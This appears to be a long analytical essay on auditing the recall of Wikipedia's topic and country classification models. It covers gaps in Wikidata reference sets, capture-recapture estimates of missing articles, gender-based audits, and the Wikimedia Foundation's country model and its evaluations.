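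The model's misses followed a pattern. It found jobs described as remote near the top of a short posting, but often missed jobs where a long posting mentioned remote work only once. Long postings tended to be for better-paid jobs, so the missed remote jobs paid about 8 per cent more than similar ones the model found. As a result, a calculation based on the model's labels underestimated the pay difference between remote and other jobs by nearly 40 per cent. Labelling more postings would not have corrected this, because the model would have kept missing the same kind of job. The topic model's misses among Libyan articles may follow a pattern too.

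Farahat's remedy is to read both labelled and unlabelled postings from every part of the data. A simple random sample would waste most of the effort. In the tenth of the data where remote work was rarest, employers had listed only 44 of the 3,536 unlabelled postings as remote, so someone who read 100 of them would expect to find about one. In the tenth where remote work was most common, the figure was 743 of 2,852, or about one in four.

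A Wikipedia auditor could divide the unassigned articles in a similar way. Suppose 500 of them show some sign of belonging to Northern Africa, such as a link to Tripoli or a score just below the threshold, and 100,000 show none. If 60 of 100 articles read from the smaller pile belong to the region, that pile contains about 300 missed articles. If one of 500 articles read from the larger pile belongs, the estimate for that pile is 200, with an interval from about 35 to 1,100. Most of the uncertainty in such an audit comes from the largest pile, because each article read there represents 200 and a single misjudged article could change the result considerably.

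Farahat also used two readers and a written rule, and hid the salaries from them. When a person could see the salaries, their decisions about which jobs were remote varied with pay about three times as steeply as when the salaries were hidden. Farahat calls this suggestive but not conclusive. Wikipedia's auditors should likewise hide the model's scores, and agree beforehand on how to treat cases such as a painter who left the country as a child.

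Reading individual articles can also reveal causes that a table of rates would not show. In Wikimedia Foundation's *Request to host article-country model on Lift Wing*, Isaac Johnson describes a French article on meatballs that the country model assigned to Tunisia. A box at the foot of the page had many links to Tunisian dishes. An auditor who sorted missed articles by cause might find some with hardly any links, others whose links have no vectors, and others that resemble articles without tags. Some would turn out not to belong to the region, which would be a mistake in the reference set.

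### When the reference set has gaps of its own

Wikidata does not record a country for every article, and the articles with a recorded country differ from the rest. When Johnson planned the evaluation of the country model, he warned on Wikimedia Phabricator that the absent countries were "not missing at random". Wikidata often records a person's citizenship but seldom the countries where a species lives. The model used links to fill such gaps. Testing it on articles that already had a country in Wikidata would provide little evidence of how well the links worked for species.

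An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose an edition has 1,000 articles about Morocco and 1,000 about Libya, and that the topic model finds 75 per cent of the articles with a country in Wikidata and 30 per cent of the others:

| | Country in Wikidata | Found | No country in Wikidata | Found | True recall | Recall in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 900 | 675 | 100 | 30 | 70.5% | 75% |
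| Libya | 400 | 300 | 600 | 180 | 48% | 75% |

The edition covers Libya and Morocco equally, but the model misses far more of the Libyan articles. The audit would therefore count more than twice as many articles about Morocco, while gaps in the reference set would make recall look equal. These results would wrongly suggest that the Libyan articles were missing from the edition and that the model treated both countries alike.

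Statisticians distinguish three ways facts can be missing. If they are *missing completely at random*, the recorded cases are a fair sample. If they are *missing at random*, the gaps depend only on things the researcher can see, such as a person's birth year or the number of language editions with an article. The researcher can then correct for the gaps by giving more weight to recorded people who resemble the unrecorded ones. If they are *missing not at random*, the gaps depend on the missing fact itself, and no adjustment based on the recorded data is sure to work.

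Kronk tested the facts that Wikidata records about people and rejected the hypothesis that any of them were missing completely at random. Gender, citizenship and birthplace looked closer to missing at random, while ethnicity and sexual orientation did not. She notes that her tests could not prove which description was right, because that would require knowing the missing values. Her results support weighting a reference set by gender or citizenship, but not relying on that set without also reading some of the articles it leaves out.

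Gender data make a more complete reference set than citizenship data. In Kronk's data, 80.28 per cent of people had a recorded gender, about twice the share with a recorded citizenship. Both shares are probably higher among people with a Wikipedia article, so Johnson's impression that Wikidata covers citizenship well may be right for them.

The amount of detail in Wikidata also varies between countries. Nwachukwu and colleagues grouped writers by how much Wikidata recorded about them. The group with the least information contained 80 per cent of Nigerian male writers and 66 per cent of Nigerian female writers, compared with about a third of British writers of either sex. The study included only writers with a recorded citizenship. If Wikidata omits citizenship more often for Nigerians, a reference set built this way will include a smaller share of Nigerian writers than of British ones, and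 the Nigerians it includes will tend to be the better documented ones.

Using several sources reduces the problem. Johnson compared Wikidata facts, links and categories on 100 random English articles. About 20 per cent of the countries came only from links, 10 per cent only from categories and 7 per cent only from Wikidata. Some of the countries found through links may have been wrong, but a reference set built from Wikidata alone would have left out many correct ones. Categories are especially useful because the topic model does not use them. Wikidata now connects some categories explicitly to countries, and Johnson suggested using these to check for countries missing from the other two sources.

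### Estimating the total from two lists

Two incomplete lists can sometimes be used to estimate how many articles are missing from both. Ecologists use this idea to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch more. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), a survey of methods for finding what databases lack, gives an example in which seven fish are marked and 40 per cent of the second catch have marks. The seven marked fish are therefore about 40 per cent of the population, which is roughly 17.

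For Wikipedia, suppose the classifier finds 600 articles about a country, Wikidata lists 500, and 400 are on both lists. The classifier found 400 of Wikidata's 500, so its estimated recall is 80 per cent. The estimated number of articles is 600 / 0.8, or

600 × 500 / 400 = 750.

Together the lists contain 700 different articles, so about 50 are on neither. If 60 of the classifier's 600 articles did not belong to the country and were not on Wikidata's list, the estimated total would fall to 540 × 500 / 400 = 675, but estimated recall would still be 80 per cent. Such errors therefore inflate the estimated total without changing the estimated recall.

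The method assumes that being on one list makes an article no more likely to be on the other. On Wikipedia this is doubtful, because a well-known subject tends to have both a detailed Wikidata record and an article full of links. The same three totals could come from an edition with 875 articles:

| | Articles | Found by the classifier | Listed in Wikidata | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known subjects | 500 | 450 | 400 | 360 |
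| Obscure subjects | 375 | 150 | 100 | 40 |
| Total | 875 | 600 | 500 | 400 |

True recall is 600 out of 875, or 69 per cent, rather than the estimated 80 per cent. The overlap method undercounts the total by 125 articles only because it treats well-known and obscure subjects alike. Applied to each row separately, it gives the correct totals of 500 and 375. An auditor cannot observe how well known a subject is, but could group articles by length or by number of language editions, estimate the total for each group, and add up the estimates. If some dependence remains within these groups, the estimate of recall will still be too high.

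Comparing the topic model with the country model would make this problem worse, because both use links. Wikidata and Wikipedia's categories are not fully independent either, since Wikidata has imported some statements from Wikipedia.

The method can only count the population that both lists come from. The classifier's list and Wikidata's list include only existing articles, so an auditor cannot use their overlap to estimate how many Libyan novelists have no article. Similarly, according to the survey, the technique fails when researchers draw their samples from a database instead of from the world outside it. To count unwritten articles, an auditor would need lists from outside Wikipedia, such as a library catalogue and a register of literary prizes.

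*Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs* (2019) estimates how many entries are missing from a class in Wikidata, such as cathedrals in Mexico. It treats each edit that mentions a cathedral as a sighting and compares the sightings from successive months. If most of the cathedrals in a month's edits have appeared before, few are probably left to add. According to the survey, these estimates approached the true number for five of the eight classes tested. They can be too high when one contributor adds many entries at once, because a large number of entries seen only once raises the estimate of how many are missing. A bot that creates thousands of articles about villages would have the same effect.

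### 75,000 combinations

Nobody can check the country model by hand for every country in every language. Johnson observed that most people would use it for one country in one edition, so only its quality for that combination would matter to them. About 300 languages and 250 countries make 75,000 combinations, and he wanted at least ten checks for each, ideally 50. His own checks took about 30 seconds per article with machine translation. At that speed, ten checks per combination would take 6,250 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, and 50 would take about 17 years.

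A reference set lets a computer do most of this work, but many combinations contain too few articles to test. The uninhabited Heard Island and McDonald Islands have 156 articles across all editions, about one for every two languages. Running all 75,000 tests at the 95 per cent level would also produce about 3,750 false alarms, even if recall were identical everywhere.

Johnson decided to check a random sample of all articles, another from English Wikipedia because many translations start there, and extra articles for countries where the model relied heavily on links. This was a sensible way to decide whether the model was ready and to look for faults he could fix, but it was not designed to show whether recall was lower for Libya than for Morocco.

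An audit of the Moroccan case would take much less work, because it needs only one region. An auditor could use the public file of country predictions to count the articles that each of the five tested editions has about each Northern African country, using only the predictions based on Wikidata and categories to avoid relying on links twice. The auditor could then check which of those articles had the Northern Africa topic. Reading 100 articles for each of seven countries and territories in one edition would take about six hours at Johnson's pace. The editions and the model have changed since 2020, so the results would describe the present more reliably than the original sample.

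### Auditing by gender

Measuring recall for women and men requires knowing each person's gender, and many biographies are about living people. Kronk warns that privacy limits how far researchers can audit gender and sexual diversity. The safest reference set uses only genders that Wikidata already records. Guessing from names or photographs would fill some gaps, but it would assign a gender to people who had not stated one, and it would probably be wrong more often for names the program had rarely seen. A recorded gender can also be wrong or unwelcome, so an audit should publish group totals, not lists of people.

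Small groups are harder to report on. Only 0.02 per cent of the people with a recorded gender in Kronk's data, about 1,000 worldwide, were listed as non-binary or trans. In most editions, a table of non-binary novelists from one country would include too few people to measure recall reliably, and it might identify them. Leaving them out would hide any failure that affects them. Combining countries and editions would allow at least a rough estimate, but it could not show where the failures occur.

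Women from countries with few articles also need a separate count, because a model could have acceptable recall for women and for Tunisians while missing most Tunisian women. In Tomar's experiment, methods that narrowed a gap by race or sex made results worse for some combination of the two in 69.9 per cent of cases. The same happened in 55.0 per cent of comparisons between simple reruns, so chance accounted for much of it.

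An auditor can treat people without a recorded gender as a separate group and measure how often the model assigns their articles to Biography, without guessing their gender. If recall is much lower for this group than for women and men with a recorded gender, the published recall figures for women and men are probably too high.

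## What changes when labels come from Wikidata and other sources

Wikidata can supply an article's labels as well as check them. The Wikimedia Foundation's country model takes labels from Wikidata and uses no WikiProject tags. If someone records a Tunisian novelist's citizenship on Wikidata, her article in any language can get the label Tunisia, even if she has no article in English. An Arabic-speaking editor can add the citizenship, and it takes effect the next time somebody edits the article, with no need to retrain the model.

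### How the country model assigns a country

The model begins with the subject's Wikidata record. Some facts, such as citizenship, identify a country directly. If the record has coordinates, the model finds the country whose borders contain them.

It then reads the article's categories. Wikidata links some of these, such as "Rivers of Egypt", to a country. Isaac Johnson added this step in 2024 after advice from editors who write about biodiversity, according to Wikimedia Phabricator.

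The model assigns an article to every country with at least one such fact or category, and each country's score depends on how many it has. When Wikimedia Foundation engineers tried this on the English article about the Nile, Egypt had one fact and three categories and scored 1. Kenya, Tanzania, Eritrea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had one fact each and received the minimum score of 0.5. These scores measure how thoroughly editors have documented each country's connection with the river, which may differ from how much the river matters there.

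Finally, the model looks up the countries of the articles that the page links to. A country qualifies if at least three links lead to articles about it and its weighted share of the links is at least a quarter:

weighted share = (links to the country × its weight) / (weighted total of all links).

The weight is lower for countries that are common on Wikipedia, so links to the United States, Britain and France count for less. The English article on the Battle of Kotli, in Kashmir, shows the effect. It had no Wikidata record when Johnson tested it, so the model had to rely on links:

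| Country | Links | Weighted share | Share per link | Assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 9 | 0.372 | 0.041 | Yes |
| India | 13 | 0.370 | 0.028 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 0.047 | 0.024 | No |
| China | 1 | 0.030 | 0.030 | No |

Each link to Pakistan counted about 1.7 times as much as one to the United Kingdom and 1.4 times as much as one to India, so Pakistan tied with India despite having fewer links.

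The weighting can determine whether the model includes a country. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Update the article-country isvc to use Wikilinks for predictions* gives the result for Elizabeth, Lady Thurles, a noblewoman whose article had no fact or category naming a country. The United Kingdom had 21.5 links (some count only in part) and a share of 0.41, while Ireland had 9 links and a share of 0.29. If links to Ireland had carried the same weight as links to the United Kingdom, Ireland's share would have been about 0.19, and the model would have left it out.

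Links to articles without a country also belong in the total. When a test version omitted them, the article on nutmeg got a share of 0.32 for China. Restoring them lowered the share to 0.21, below the minimum. The model then assigned no country to nutmeg, although the correct answer is Indonesia.

The minimum share also means that links can identify at most four countries per article, since no more than four can each have a quarter of the total. Links alone could therefore never identify all the countries that fought in the Second World War. Isaac Johnson thought this might be acceptable, because someone looking for articles about one country probably doesn't want an article about the whole war.

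Every label must come from a fixed list of 250 countries and territories, based on international standard codes. A list that Johnson used in 2022 listed Wales separately, partly because Wales has its own Wikipedia edition, but the current list has only the United Kingdom. In the Abkhaz edition, the model assigns the article on the Republic of Abkhazia to Georgia, from which Abkhazia claims independence. Abkhaz editors cannot change the list by adding links or categories.

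### Tests of the country model

In 2024 the foundation compared the model's assignments with people's judgements on three samples:

| Sample | Articles | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, all language editions | 100 | 0.975 | 0.772 |
| Random, English edition | 50 | 0.950 | 0.691 |
| Chosen for uncertain predictions | 170 | 0.675 | 0.829 |

The model easily exceeded the foundation's targets of 70 per cent precision and 50 per cent recall on both random samples. The published figures imply that it made 80 assignments in the first sample, of which two were wrong, and missed 23 of the 101 correct countries. In the English sample it missed 17 of 55. The 95 per cent intervals for recall are 68 to 84 per cent and 56 to 80 per cent, so the samples are too small to show that the model does worse in English.

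All four wrong assignments in the random samples went to countries that already have a great many articles. The model assigned the United Kingdom to an American band whose music had partly British origins, and to a chess move that several British people had written about. It assigned Germany to a tractor made by a German company, and the United States to a theatre term because the article used American examples.

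The missed countries matter more for coverage. In an earlier check of 50 articles, Johnson disagreed with the model on six, always because it had left out a country. Three of the six were about species whose native countries appeared in the text. The model also assigned an article about a British diplomat in France only to the United Kingdom, and one about a Canadian film by an Ethiopian filmmaker, set in Ethiopia, only to Canada.

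Johnson thought that more links or Wikidata facts about Ethiopia would probably have corrected the film's label, but he saw no general solution. We can't tell from one film how common the problem is. Still, filmmakers from poorer countries often depend on foreign producers, and if a film's record gives only the country of production, the film will be listed under the producer's country. Someone searching for Ethiopian cinema would then miss films like this one.

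The sample of uncertain predictions was a deliberate worst case. Many of its articles were about countries that the model often assigns from links alone, such as Vatican City. The model assigned the United States Minor Outlying Islands to articles about American states because some editions add a box that links to every state and territory. The higher recall in this sample does not show that the model handles such articles well, because the foundation chose only articles for which the model had made a prediction and so excluded those where it found nothing.

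None of these tests measured recall for separate countries. About 1.5 per cent of the model's assignments are to Northern African countries and about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan ones, so a random sample of 80 assignments would contain about one to Northern Africa and three to sub-Saharan Africa. Recall for Libya could be far below 77 per cent without noticeably changing the overall result.

The model's output does suggest that links add more to some countries than to others. The first column of figures below gives the share of each country's assignments that rested on links alone in 2024, and the second gives the resulting increase in its total:

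| Country | From links alone | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 26.7% | 36% |
| Mozambique | 25.7% | 35% |
| United States | 18.6% | 23% |
| Nigeria | 9.7% | 11% |
| Tunisia | 6.3% | 7% |
| France | 6.2% | 7% |
| Morocco | 4.3% | 4% |

Without links, the United Kingdom would have about 29 times as many articles as Tunisia. With links it has 37 times as many, despite the weighting. Some of the difference may be real, because songs, species and general subjects often have no country on Wikidata, though many may have a connection with Britain. Some is probably error. The figures for Mozambique and France show that a country's wealth doesn't determine the pattern. But a tool that needs a balanced list could reasonably rank assignments from facts and categories above those from links, as Johnson suggested.

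### The country model in use

The country model went into service in February 2025 using only facts and categories, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Create event stream for article-country model-server hosted on LiftWing*. It makes a new prediction whenever someone edits an article and sends the result to Wikipedia's search index, so people can search with "articlecountry:" followed by a country.

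Engineers had planned to take the countries of linked articles from the same index, which stays up to date, but the connection was too unstable. They estimated that leaving out links would lose 20 to 30 per cent of predictions, so they added links later in 2025 using a fixed copy of the data. The copy does not include articles written after it was made, so if editors write twenty new articles about Libyan towns, links to those towns will not help the model recognise other Libyan articles until someone updates the copy.

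The engineers also tried to avoid another slow changeover like the one that had left old topic predictions in the index. Johnson found that roughly a fifth of English articles had not been edited since 2023 or earlier, so waiting for edits would have left many without a country prediction. He prepared predictions for 39.6 million articles to load all at once. The engineers had to pause the upload when it delayed other search updates, and planned to continue more slowly.

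Content Translation gained a country filter in the summer of 2025, so a translator can now choose Tunisia instead of all of Africa. The design in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Unified Dashboard* allows only one filter at a time, so a translator cannot filter for articles about Tunisian women.

With country labels, a tool could also avoid another all-Moroccan sample by drawing two articles each from Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia, Libya and Egypt instead of ten from Northern Africa as a whole. The regional topic doesn't allow this because it doesn't identify an article's country.

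### Gender as a recorded fact

The foundation's staff propose a similar change for biographies. The revised topic model would check Wikidata for whether the subject is human and which gender is recorded, instead of predicting the Biography and Women topics, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. Frida Kahlo, whose score of 0.275 keeps her out of the Women topic, would be included because Wikidata records her as female.

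Recall could rise substantially. The current model finds about 42 per cent of the articles labelled Women, while Huq and Ciampaglia matched all but about 2.6 per cent of English biographies to a Wikidata record with the facts they needed, including gender. If a search found 97 per cent of women's biographies and 77 per cent of a country's articles, and the errors were independent, it would find about 75 per cent of the biographies of women from that country. The comparable estimate for the current Women and Northern Africa topics is 24 per cent. The true figure for Tunisian women is probably below 75 per cent, because Wikidata's gaps are not random and less prominent women are likely to have the thinnest records.

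Unlike a prediction, a lookup also fails when an article has no Wikidata record. The current model can score a new article as soon as it has links, but the revised one could not identify it as a biography until someone had created the record. The article on the Battle of Kotli had no record, and the country model at first returned an error instead of using the article's links. Engineers fixed this, but links cannot be the fallback for gender if the aim is to stop guessing it.

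The new Women topic would omit articles whose subjects have no gender, such as "Women in science" or a women's football league. Someone who wants to improve coverage of women's history may need those articles as much as the biographies. The staff acknowledged this loss and hoped new topics could partly make up for it. Keeping a separate topic for women-related subjects would also prevent the confusion that now makes the Women label useless for measuring the gender gap.

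Even a lookup requires deciding whom to include. Metilli and Paolini explain in *Non-binary Gender Representation in Wikidata* that Wikidata has combined sex and gender in a single property, "sex or gender", since 2013. In December 2021 they found 1,825,280 uses of "female", 1,125 of "transgender female" and 21 of "cisgender female". Wikidata classes the last two as kinds of "female", so the new topic would include people with those values if it followed that classification.

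Another 510 people had the value "non-binary", and smaller numbers had values such as "two-spirit" or "genderfluid". They would appear under Biography but not under a topic for women or one for men. A tool could retrieve their gender directly from Wikidata, but the topic list would not help anyone find them.

### The revised topic model

Along with the fact lookups in the planned revision, Johnson updated the table that maps WikiProjects to topics, removed the overly broad STEM topic and tried out new ones, such as human rights. He also added a step that derives topics from the occupations recorded on Wikidata. This could bring Nigerian film actors into the Films topic even if nobody had tagged their articles. Films have no occupation, so their articles would still depend on tags and links.

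In late 2024 and early 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation held focus groups with editors. A group interested in biodiversity wanted to find plants with medicinal uses and species that people had endangered, which requires combining topics. A group that writes about art warned against imposing too rigid a scheme on a field whose classifications have often changed. According to the foundation's research report for the first half of 2025, the team had gathered this feedback and made its recommendations.

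At a meeting that summer, technical and product staff generally agreed that the new model was important. But the changes had come from editors' requests rather than any product team's targets, and the work stalled that September because it had no team to lead it. Wikimedia Research's *Research Report N° 13* (2025), published that December, no longer listed the topic model among the group's projects, though it included new advice on how often to retrain models. The work was still stalled in March 2026.

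Meanwhile, other engineers have kept improving the existing model's speed and availability. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Q1 FY2025-26 Goal* describes their work for Year in Review, an app feature that summarises a person's activity on Wikipedia. In spring 2026 they were still preparing the link-based model for the feature. The two models in service are therefore the topic model trained in November 2022, which still predicts regions and women, and the newer country model.

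That choice affects what readers may learn about their own reading. Johnson pointed out that the new model would provide reliable data on the gender of the people someone had read about. If Year in Review used the current Women topic instead, it could miss more than half of the women's biographies a person had read and make their reading seem more focused on men than it was.

### Other ways to recover missed articles

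The simplest fix is to set a separate threshold for each topic, which requires no retraining. In Johnson and colleagues' test, raising recall for Northern Africa from 58 to 75 per cent would have required finding 3,561 more articles. If a lower threshold added one wrong article for every right one, precision would fall from 78 to 69 per cent, just below the foundation's usual standard of 70. That could be worthwhile for an editor who can ignore irrelevant suggestions, but the additional articles could still be mostly about Morocco.

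The country model allows a more precise correction. In the invented film example, halving each country's share of tagged films, as Elkan and Noto recommend, gives thresholds of 0.45 for American films and 0.20 for Nigerian ones. A search tool could look up each article's country and apply the matching threshold, so Nigerian films scoring 0.4 would pass. Someone could estimate the share of Nigerian films with tags by taking a list of them from Wikidata and counting how many have film banners on their talk pages. The estimate would be too high if Wikidata, like the WikiProjects, mostly covered well-known films.

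Adding the missing labels before retraining would deal with the cause. A program could give the Films label to every article whose subject Wikidata records as a film, whether or not the article has a banner. This works only for subjects that Wikidata describes plainly. A record can easily show that an article is about a film or a footballer, but it may contain nothing to show that an article concerns human rights.

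Tags from other language editions would help the current model more than the revised one, though Johnson thought even the revised model might benefit on topics with few English examples. But only editions whose editors record tags in a machine-readable form could supply them, which excludes most of the smaller editions.

Adding links is quicker, and the foundation's link-suggestion tool makes it easier, but the tool may not suggest the link that is most useful for identifying a country. Many editors object to linking country names because readers already know what a country is. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, developers prepared a change to remove countries and continents from the suggestions. A beginner might still add a link to Tunis or a Tunisian prize in a novelist's article.

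A language model could also label articles, without relying on tags or links. It could use the text of an Arabic biography to label a woman as a novelist in Tunis, even if the article had only two links. But it might miss a country or occupation that a long article mentions only once, as the language model in Farahat's study often did with remote work. A topic model trained on its labels would then learn to miss the same articles. Before training, people would need to check a sample for each region and gender, including articles the language model left unlabeled. Stronger language models may make fewer of these errors, but people would still need to check which groups the errors affect.

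For a single campaign, a hand-picked list of articles can be more reliable than any of these methods. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Include nominated collection suggestions for country filter* describes a plan to combine such lists with the country model. When a translator selects a country, up to half of the suggestions would come from a collection nominated for their language edition, and the rest from an ordinary country search. Articles on the list could appear without a topic prediction, but they would still need the right country label.

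Better labels can increase the number of articles only indirectly, by helping people decide what to write. Even a perfect classifier would label 20.34 per cent of English biographies as being about women, because it can only sort existing articles. If the Tunisian novelist has an article in Arabic, a correct country label can help a translator into English find it. If she has no article in any language, Content Translation can't suggest one to translate, and an editor would have to learn about her from outside Wikipedia.
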